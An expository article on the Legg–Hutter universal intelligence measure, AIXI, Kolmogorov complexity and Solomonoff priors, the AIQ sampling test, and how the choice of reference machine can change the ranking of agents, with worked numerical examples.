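# The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence and its updateless variants

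## Agents, environments and the weighting of simple hypotheses

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence assigns a single number to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) defines that number as the agent's expected total reward, averaged over every environment that obeys a computable rule, with simpler environments given more weight. No computer can calculate it exactly. Its use has been mostly theoretical, as a target for practical tests to approximate and as a scale on which the highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal and incomputable agent that Hutter had described earlier. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still uses the measure to explain what human-level and superhuman AI mean, though the report says it does not apply the measure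 literally.

The original measure treats the agent as outside the world and exchanging signals with it, but a real program runs on hardware that is part of the world. In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, began to publish variants that score such programs. They borrow from updateless decision theory, the view that an agent should follow the policy that looks best given its beliefs before any observations. Both the original measure and the variants need a rule for acting, a mathematical description of a world, and a way to weight some possible worlds more than others.

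### From psychologists' definitions to a loop of signals

Legg and Hutter started with definitions of human intelligence from psychology. *Universal Intelligence* quotes ten, including W. V. Bingham's (the ability to solve new problems) and Robert Sternberg's (skill in achieving one's goals within one's own culture). Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also refer to success, which implies a goal, and emphasize learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter summarized these features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

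That phrase doesn't mention any particular mental ability. A statement signed by 52 experts had listed several, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition covers these abilities implicitly, because they help people achieve goals, and that a machine might succeed using abilities that humans lack. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the phrase as one of the closest things researchers have to a consensus. Legg and Hutter themselves had collected more than 70 competing definitions.

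Legg and Hutter formalised the phrase using the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the exchange repeats. The set-up includes rewards because some agents cannot be told a goal in words, but they can be rewarded for doing the right thing and left to find out what that is. The goal is therefore part of the environment, as is everything else the agent interacts with only through these signals, including any body it has.

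Four terms describe this loop:

- A **history** is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.
- A **policy** is a rule that gives the next action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history.
- An **environment** is a rule that gives the odds of each observation and reward, for every possible history and latest action.
- The **expected total reward** of a policy in an environment is the sum of all the rewards that follow when the two interact, averaged over whatever chance is involved.

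Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins the best guess is 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing 2 is right in 81% of rounds and guessing 1 in only 18%.

Suppose a right guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and compare two policies. The steady policy always guesses 1. The copying policy guesses 1 in the first round and the number of heads from the first toss in every later round. Their expected total rewards are as follows.

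| Policy | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| Copying | 0.438 | 0.434 |

Because it is flexible, the copying policy scores slightly lower than the other policy when the coins are fair and much higher when they are not. A single ranking of the two therefore requires some way to combine their scores across the two environments.

Legg and Hutter had to choose how to weigh early rewards against later ones, and the shrinking prizes reflect that choice. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, before it finds a way to earn 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate makes the agent give little weight to rewards beyond some horizon,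 which is about 20 rounds for a discount factor of 0.95. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late rewards, so no separate discount rate is needed.

### One policy, many programs

A policy is a mathematical function, and the definition doesn't specify where it comes from. Legg and Hutter allow a computer, a person pressing buttons, or even a function that no computer can evaluate. A program is code that runs on some machine and computes a policy. Infinitely many programs compute the same policy, just as infinitely many programs print "hello world", an example from Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. One program for the steady policy just outputs 1. Another could first factor a large number, discard the answer and then output 1. The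 second program takes longer and uses more electricity, but both get the same score if the score depends only on actions and rewards. That is harmless as long as the time and electricity don't matter and nobody else can read the code.

### Which environments, and why not equally

Legg and Hutter take a "wide range" of environments to mean every rule for generating observations and rewards that a computer can calculate. They don't include all possible rules, since most have no finite description and no structure for an agent to learn. The rules they include can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate the odds of a fair coin's tosses, even though no program can predict them.

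Infinitely many environments remain, so they cannot all have the same positive weight if the weights are to add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields those four numbers and then gives 58.

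Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note for every "Yes". At the thirteenth note, a sensible player says "Yes" again and the stranger shoots the player, as planned from the start. A player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter want a measure that still rates the sensible player as intelligent. This requires averaging over many environments in which such patterns mostly hold.

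An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment with intricate physics that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because an agent that reasons well has to form hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that turn out not to affect its reward.

### Simplicity in bits

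Legg and Hutter measure complexity by counting the bits in a description, which must be a program. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Some machines of this kind are universal, meaning they can imitate any other such machine when given a suitable encoding of it. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal. The universal machine chosen for measuring descriptions is called the reference machine.

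The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce x. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical string of a thousand random digits has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that specifies its rule. No program can compute K in general, because some short candidate program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish and print x.

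Legg and Hutter give an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 because programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails until the digits form a valid program, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No run of tosses can produce two different programs, because one would have to begin with the other, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. For instance, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. If every string of bits were valid, the strings of each length would contribute a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths would grow without limit.

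The same coin-tossing process defines the Solomonoff measure, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as a starting point for prediction. A universal machine reads an endless stream of random bits and prints as it goes. The measure M(x) of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. Equivalently, it is the sum of 2^(−length) over all minimal programs whose output begins with x, where a program is minimal if removing bits from its end would mean the output no longer begins with x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum.

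One can also weight each computable probability rule by 2^(−K) and mix their predictions. (Strictly, the mixture includes some rules that a computer can only approximate from below.) *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates the result that this mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter find this agreement striking, because the random-bits version treats all inputs alike and a preference for simplicity follows. They take it as a justification of Occam's razor. The argument seems weaker than that, because the inputs it treats alike are those of one particular machine, which somebody has to choose.

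### What happens when the machine changes

How much that choice matters is the subject of the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since V is universal, some program of c bits makes V imitate U. Put this interpreter in front of any program written for U, and V will produce the same output. Hence, for every x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c,

and the same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter of some other length. Changing the machine therefore changes K by at most a constant, which does not depend on x.

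The constant can be large. Even a 20-bit interpreter, which would be extremely short, lets weights shift by a factor of about a million. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1 because its designer has built the string in. They regard such machines as pathological and assume a "natural" one, meaning one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on that reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

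The choice of machine does little lasting damage to prediction. Suppose a predictor sees the bits of a computable sequence one at a time and always bets on the continuation that M makes more probable. Whenever it is wrong, the new bit refutes programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The weight starts at no more than 1 and never drops below 2^(−K), the weight of the shortest correct program, whose length is K bits. The predictor can therefore be wrong at most K times in the infinite sequence. If K is 100 on one machine and the interpreter takes 20 bits, the limit on the other machine is 120. Jan Leike concludes in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that changing the machine alters the number of errors only by a constant. The limit is finite for every machine, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) warns that a poor enough machine can make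 it arbitrarily large. Leike also shows that no such theorem holds for AIXI, which has to act as well as predict.

### An average over what?

In the coin game, changing the weights alone can change which policy scores higher. Suppose fair coins and 90% coins were the only two environments. If the shortest description of the fair game is two bits shorter, the fair game gets four times the weight, and the copying policy scores slightly higher, 0.437 to 0.436. If it is three bits shorter, the steady policy scores higher, 0.464 to 0.437.

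Some critics object to the weights and others to the averaging itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for combining them. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a more basic assumption, that performances in different environments are comparable enough to be summed. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that such definitions don't provide a concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty.

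Genewein and colleagues concede that averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to measure intelligence for anyone who wants AI that is useful in this one. One could include only tasks of present or future human interest, but such a hard limit would invalidate many of the optimality results proved for AIXI. They also mention a softer option, keeping every computable world but choosing a different reference machine so that the worlds people care about have shorter descriptions.

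## The Legg–Hutter measure and the order it gives

The coin game had only two environments, so two weights were enough to rank its policies. Legg and Hutter extend the same calculation to every computable environment. They define the score of a policy π, which they call its universal intelligence, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose rewards can never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.

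A weighted sum is hard to avoid. Scoring a policy by its worst or best result wouldn't distinguish between policies, because some environments never give any reward and others give full reward whatever the agent does. Equal weights are impossible over infinitely many environments, and they would also expose the measure to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all search methods do equally well when every problem counts equally. Bruce Edmonds had argued from this theorem that universal intelligence cannot exist. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights are unequal.

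The weights add up to at most 1 and the cap on total reward keeps V between 0 and 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1. Without the cap, an environment that gave a reward of 1 in every round forever would give many policies an infinite score, and Υ could not rank them.

The cap on reward looks odd if the environment is the whole universe, since there is no reason to expect the universe to limit rewards. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe contains no rewards as such. Something has to interpret its state as good or bad for the agent, and a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to do this. They don't leave the interpretation to the agent, because a perfect agent would award itself the maximum. To keep the model simple, they treat the goal system as part of the environment, where a cap is easy to impose.

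### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose only three environments existed, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and badly in the others, while a generalist performs moderately well in the two simpler ones.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
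| C | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.106 | 0.222 |

Both policies earn a total of 1.4 across the three environments, so a plain average would rate them equal, and the generalist leads only because of the weights. Environment C can add at most 1/32, or about 0.031, to any policy's score, and the specialist already gets all of that. The specialist could overtake the generalist only if C had a shorter description, which a different reference machine could give it. At 2 bits instead of 5, C would count as much as A, and the specialist would lead by 0.325 to 0.288.

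### From random choice to foresight

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that picks every action at random exploits no regularity and does well only in environments where any agent would. They expect it to score lowest of any agent that isn't trying to fail. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a maximiser.

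Legg and Hutter use IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of a specialist. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits (an illustrative figure), perfect chess would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score. They conclude that Deep Blue's score is very low, but they don't say whether it is higher than the random agent's, which would depend on what Deep Blue did when its input was not a chess position.

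The next agent is a simple learner that Legg and Hutter call "basic". It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Legg and Hutter argue that it earns more reward than the random agent in almost all environments. They also rank it above Deep Blue, which misses even trivial regularities outside chess.

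The comparison with the random agent is plausible, but they don't prove it. Somebody could write an environment that keeps a copy of the basic agent's table and gives reward only when the agent being tested avoids the action with the best record in that table. With two actions, the random agent would get half of the available reward and the basic agent only 5%. The program for such an environment has to include the basic agent's learning method, so its weight is fairly small, and the basic agent presumably makes up the loss in other environments. But the basic agent isn't better in every environment, so its higher rank depends on the weights.

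Two small environments show what the basic agent lacks. In the first, the actions are "up" and "down", and the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) in round k if its action differs from the previous one. Alternating earns every reward, but the basic agent's table doesn't take the agent's last action into account. An agent called "2back", whose table covers the last two rounds, can learn to alternate.

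The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every round. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives a much larger one, so climbing and then sliding gives over five times as much reward as resting for two rounds. Both the basic agent and 2back choose whichever action gives the most reward in the next round, so they mostly rest and climb only by chance. An agent called "2forward" adds up its reward estimates for the next two rounds, so it climbs.

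Legg and Hutter infer that 2forward outranks 2back and that 2back outranks the basic agent, because each can adapt to anything that the simpler one can adapt to. They say less about the reward an agent loses while adapting. A table that covers two rounds has many more entries to fill, and the total reward includes every round that the agent spends filling them. The copying policy in the coin game also lost reward because of its flexibility when the coins were fair. For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two scores higher. They don't know where a person would rank either. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might not be far behind people in unfamiliar environments.

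### AIXI and the maximum

One can find the highest-scoring policy by merging all the environments into one. Imagine a lottery that picks an environment with probability proportional to its weight and then makes the agent play there without revealing which one it is. A policy's expected reward in this lottery is Υ(π), up to a constant factor that is the same for every policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes the measure in this way, as the value of a policy in a universal mixture of environments. AIXI is the policy that does best in the mixture, and it chooses its actions as follows:

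1. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each round it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation and reward that followed.
3. For each possible action it works out the expected future reward under the current weights, assuming that it will also choose the best action in every later situation.
4. It takes the action with the highest result.

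Past rewards are fixed, so a policy that maximises expected future reward after every history also maximises expected total reward from the start. Υ measures expected total reward in the mixture, so no policy can score higher than AIXI.

A miniature version for the coin game needs only two hypotheses. Suppose the fair game has weight 0.8 and the game with 90% coins has weight 0.2. A guess of 1 is right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.436 and a guess of 2 with probability 0.362, so the agent guesses 1. If both coins then land heads, the weights shift to about 0.55 and 0.45, because two heads are more likely with the biased coins. A guess of 2 is now right with probability about 0.50 and a guess of 1 with probability about 0.36, so the agent switches to 2.

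Under these weights the miniature agent's expected total reward is about 0.47, compared with 0.437 for the copying policy and 0.436 for the steady one. With fair coins, however, the miniature agent earns less than the steady policy's 0.5, because an early pair of heads can mislead it. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that the full AIXI has the highest average reward but not the highest reward in every environment.

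The agent's guesses in this game don't affect what it sees, so it doesn't need to experiment. Where experiments would help, AIXI needs no separate rule for them, because step 3 already includes the later rewards that new information makes possible. AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment.

Hutter first described AIXI along with an ordering of agents that reflected its equations, and Legg and Hutter later derived Υ from that ordering. AIXI's place at the top is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also warn against careless comparisons with today's systems. AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with other methods of learning, and a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because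 the guarantee for AIXI applies only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks.

### What a computer can and cannot find out

No program can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K. A computer can raise its estimate of an environment's weight as it finds shorter descriptions, but it cannot determine in general when the estimate is final. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as computable only asymptotically. They note as a further obstacle that in practice nobody can tell whether a given program will respect the cap on total reward.

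AIXI is even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that by default AIXI is not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's next action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and ties are difficult to detect. Another is a technical feature of how Hutter defined value over an infinite future. An agent that accepts nearly optimal actions and uses a modified definition of value is limit computable. However, finding a policy within a fixed margin of the best remains undecidable, so no program is guaranteed to find one.

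Such policies exist, and some are computable. For any given margin, we can pick finitely many environments that carry almost all the weight, and a number of rounds after which AIXI has little reward left to earn in any of them. AIXI's choices for those rounds fit into a finite table, and a program that looks up its actions in the table will score within the margin of AIXI. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether some theorem might limit all computable agents to scores below a bound lower than AIXI's score, and this argument rules that out. It doesn't show how to find the table, which might also be far too large to build.

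The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar table to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence. He imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent works if it succeeds across a wide range of environments, so their measure ignores how much computation an agent uses.

They also say a definition need not also be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer a clean definition that tests can only approximate.

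### A test by random sampling

Legg and Veness built such a test in 2011 and named its result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their software generates random programs, treats each one as an environment and averages the agent's rewards over the sample. It doesn't need to calculate K, because random sampling produces short programs more often, as in the Solomonoff measure. This saves a lot of computation. The C-test, an earlier test that uses sequence puzzles, required more than 2 trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

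The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. In each round the program can read the agent's past actions, and it writes a reward between −100 and 100 followed by an observation. The software discards programs that need more than 1,000 steps in a round. Legg and Veness also dropped the cap on total reward and used runs of fixed length in which all rounds count equally. Each program runs twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random should score 0.

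They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses every action by chance.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

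In runs of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness had expected. Random scored 0, and Legg and Veness plot the other agents between roughly 35 and 60. They used 10,000 samples per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed much more computing. In shorter runs, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI's position changed while the others stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness suggest that its complex model is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations consistently raised its score, but letting it remember more than eight steps of context did not clearly help.

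The order was also stable when Legg and Veness changed the number of tape symbols or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. These were minor changes to one very simple machine. They acknowledge that they provided only one data point and that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The expected order came from intuition about the agents, so the result mainly shows that a sampled version of Υ agrees with that intuition for small learning algorithms.

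Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. The results for Freq and the Q-learning agents matched the original well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. The number of available actions also seemed to matter, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but warned that it was sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough.

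Researchers have since applied the test to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared two such methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation, with ordinary Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely after short training. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) applied the test to a neural-network form of Q-learning.

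### Does the measure favour easy tasks?

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) raises two objections to Υ. One is that easy environments count too much. For any ε > 0, all but finitely many environments have a combined weight below ε, while a single simple environment can weigh far more. Hibbard argues that people judge one another differently, giving more credit for harder problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the others.

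The mathematical part of the objection is right, but it applies to any infinite set of positive weights with a finite total. If infinitely many weights add up to 1, some finite group of them must add up to at least 0.99. The size of that group matters more. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but also allows up to twice as many programs, so the total weight at each length can shrink slowly. For example, if the programs of length k had a total weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), those longer than 10 bits would hold 9% of the weight and those longer than 100 bits about 1%.

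To examine this balance in their own test, Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs. Almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share of the weight lay on programs of 20 symbols or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, while by a length of 30 symbols, the two researchers could not understand many of them. The results come from one machine and a filtered sample, but they suggest that a high score takes more than mastery of a few trivial games.

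A short description doesn't guarantee an easy task, either. A few lines of code could give the agent ever larger numbers and reward it only for factoring them. Hibbard says only that environments with longer programs are usually harder. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that Υ gives credit in proportion to difficulty, but Legg and Hutter do not make that claim.

### No time to learn

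Hibbard also objects that the measure counts rewards from the first round, before the agent has had a chance to learn. This doesn't lower AIXI's score, because its actions are optimal from the start given its initial weights. But AIXI is incomputable, and people normally get time to learn before anyone judges their intelligence.

How much this matters depends on the environment. In the game that rewards alternating, less than 0.1% of the reward remains after ten rounds, so an agent that needs 20 rounds to find the pattern gets almost no reward for finding it. Another environment might spread its reward evenly over a million rounds, so that the same delay would lose the agent almost none of it. Υ includes both kinds of environment. MC-AIXI's rank changed in shorter runs, which confirms that the time allowed for learning can alter the order of real agents.

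Legg and Hutter regard learning speed as part of what they measure, since an agent that learns quickly makes efficient use of its data. Legg and Veness mention another remedy, letting agents train on sample environments before the test. That would address Hibbard's complaint, but it would change what the score describes. A trained agent follows a different policy from an untrained copy of itself, and if it scores higher, Υ does not separate the effect of what it learned beforehand from its ability to learn something new.

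Hibbard's own solution abandons the weighted sum. The environment produces a sequence of bits, and the agent tries to predict each one. The environment receives the predictions and may use them to make its bits harder to predict. In the version for finite machines, level m contains every environment with at most m internal states. An agent passes a level if it eventually stops making mistakes against each environment in that level. Its intelligence is the highest level it passes, and the time it needs serves as a finer measure.

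For every level, there is a finite machine that passes it. The machine lists all the environments in the level, predicts whatever the first one on the list would do next, and deletes any that turn out to be wrong. The list is finite, so the machine must eventually stop making mistakes. No finite machine passes every level, because a large enough environment can simulate the machine and always output the opposite of its prediction. A year earlier, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had tried to correct the bias towards simple environments with a modified form of Υ. The hierarchy has no upper limit on the intelligence it can distinguish, but according to Hibbard, their version cannot separate agents above some level of intelligence because it uses finitely many environments.

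The hierarchy gives harder environments more credit and allows time to learn, but it covers only one kind of task, and a single failure caps an agent's level. An agent that never learns to predict one two-state environment stays below level 2, even if it can predict every other environment with up to a thousand states. Under a weighted sum, the same failure would lower the agent's score by at most that environment's weight.

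## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The generalist scored 0.222 and the specialist 0.106 when environments A, B and C had descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits. On another reference machine, the descriptions could be 5, 3 and 2 bits long. Both agents act as before and earn the same rewards, but the specialist now scores 0.2/32 + 0.2/8 + 1.0/4 = 0.281 and ranks above the generalist, which scores 0.6/32 + 0.5/8 + 0.3/4 = 0.156.

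This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because no description changed by more than 3 bits. The theorem limits the change in each K to a constant, and therefore the change in each score to a constant factor. If the two machines need interpreters of c and d bits to imitate each other, a lead is certain to survive only if it is larger than a factor of 2^(c+d). That is 64 for 3-bit interpreters, and the generalist's lead was a factor of about 2. For 20-bit interpreters it is about a trillion, and no agent is likely to have a lead that large. For example, if an environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does has a 30-bit program, every agent scores at least about a billionth. No agent scores more than 1, so no lead can exceed a factor of about a billion.

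Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change agents' relative intelligence. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple. They also judge that the ranking of their simple agents is not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Later work has examined how much an unnatural choice can distort the ranking and whether anyone can define a natural one.

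### Machines that favor one task, or none

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how to build a universal machine around any chosen environment. If that environment is chess, the one-bit program "1" runs it. A program that begins with between 1 and 20 zeros followed by a 1 never halts. After 21 zeros, the machine runs the remaining bits as an ordinary universal machine would, so it is also universal, with an interpreter of only 21 bits. But chess has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than a millionth. Perfect chess, which added about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score in the earlier illustration, now adds 1/2.

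Hibbard also proves a "no free lunch" result, in which every agent gets the same score. It applies to a finite version of the measure. An environment is a deterministic machine with n internal states, in which the current state and the agent's action fix the next state, the observation and the reward. Only a limited number of rounds count. The result needs two assumptions:

- All environments with the same number of states have equal weight.
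- No environment ever returns to an earlier state, and none runs out of states before the last round that counts.

Every agent's score is then the plain average of the possible rewards. To prove this, Hibbard picks a state and an action and pairs environments that differ only in the reward they give for that action in that state. An agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, because it cannot have been there before. It is therefore equally likely to receive either reward, whatever it has learned.

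A small example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose there are two actions, two rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. A learner repeats its first action if it got a reward of 1 and switches if it got 0. If the second round takes place in a new state, the first reward doesn't help predict the second, and the learner averages 1/2 per round like every other agent. If the environment stays in the same state, the learner averages 1/2 in the first round and 3/4 in the second, while an agent that never switches averages 1/2 in both.

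Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the second assumption, because irreversible processes are always occurring somewhere. The first assumption does not hold for Υ. However, a reference machine can give almost all the weight to a set of equally long programs that includes one for every environment of the kind Hibbard describes. The result still doesn't quite apply to Υ, because several of these programs produce the same behavior and Υ counts each behavior once. It would apply to a measure that summed over programs, as the sampling test by Legg and Veness does.

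*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, reaches a similar result for agents whose rewards count for only the first m rounds. Programs for their machine begin with m extra bits. If there are two actions, the machine swaps the agent's action in round k for the other one whenever the k-th extra bit is 1. All patterns of extra bits are equally likely, so every policy has the same expected reward and therefore the same score.

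### A prior that punishes every departure from a policy

Leike and Hutter's main construction makes AIXI follow almost any policy that a program can compute, such as always doing nothing. It works through AIXI's prior, meaning the weights it gives to environments before it has seen anything. (They discount later rewards instead of capping the total, and they scale values to lie between 0 and 1.) The construction goes as follows:

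1. Start with the ordinary universal mixture, the lottery over all environments.
2. Define a trap environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent does what the chosen policy would do. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Combine the two so that the trap outweighs the ordinary mixture by 1 to ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a legitimate universal prior.
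4. Give this prior to AIXI.

If AIXI has followed the policy so far, the trap and the ordinary mixture have assigned the same probability to everything it has seen, so their relative weights have not changed. AIXI expects a value of 0 from departing now under the trap and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099 when ε is 0.01. Following the policy has the same value under both, and AIXI keeps following it as long as that value is above 0.01.

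Even a bad policy can pass this threshold. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent predicts bits and receives a reward for each correct one. If the chosen policy gets every third bit right, AIXI follows it and earns 1/3 of the reward, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

A pure predictor is safer, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. AIXI can refute the trap only by departing from the policy, and its prior makes that experiment look too expensive. (The updateless measures share this weakness.)

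The construction also determines scores. Leike and Hutter pick a number of rounds after which discounting leaves almost no reward. Only finitely many histories fit into those rounds, so they can set ε below the policy's value in every one of them. AIXI then copies the policy throughout those rounds. Since AIXI has the top score on its own machine, the policy's score must come within any margin they choose of the top. On a suitable machine, doing nothing is therefore almost the most intelligent policy. It ranks that high because the trap takes away what better agents would have earned, while its own reward is no higher than under the ordinary mixture.

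Even AIXI can rank at or near the bottom. If its prior contains a trap for any departure from a terrible policy, it scores close to the minimum under an ordinary reference machine. Even with its prior unchanged, AIXI scores close to 0 if the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment that gives no reward after AIXI's usual first action and full reward after any other. Any agent that starts with a different action then scores close to 1.

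### Comparing policies without weights

One way to avoid choosing a machine would be to compare policies environment by environment. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition involves no weights, and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI satisfies it.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the comparison includes all computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival earns more than a given policy in one environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and no reward if it takes any other. A program for this environment needs to store only a finite history and one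 action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. The rival earns less than the given policy there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from an agent that does nothing. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes letting environments vote on which of two agents is better. This requires a rule for which infinite sets of voters form a majority, and that rule can be chosen as freely as the reference machine.

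### Would a natural machine help?

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, so an obvious reply is to use a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols in the machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid any such initial choice. He let universal machines imitate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. As Leike and Hutter report, no such distribution exists.

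Defining a natural machine as one with a short interpreter on some agreed machine still requires choosing the agreed machine. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short interpreter for the agreed machine on the candidate machine, but their figures suggest that this would not reliably exclude the trap machine. When ε is 0.01, an interpreter of only 7 bits lets the trap machine run ordinary programs. The interpreter for the trap machine on the agreed machine has to describe the favored policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. The rule works better against the machine that makes all policies equal, because making them equal for 1,000 rounds requires a 1,000-bit interpreter.

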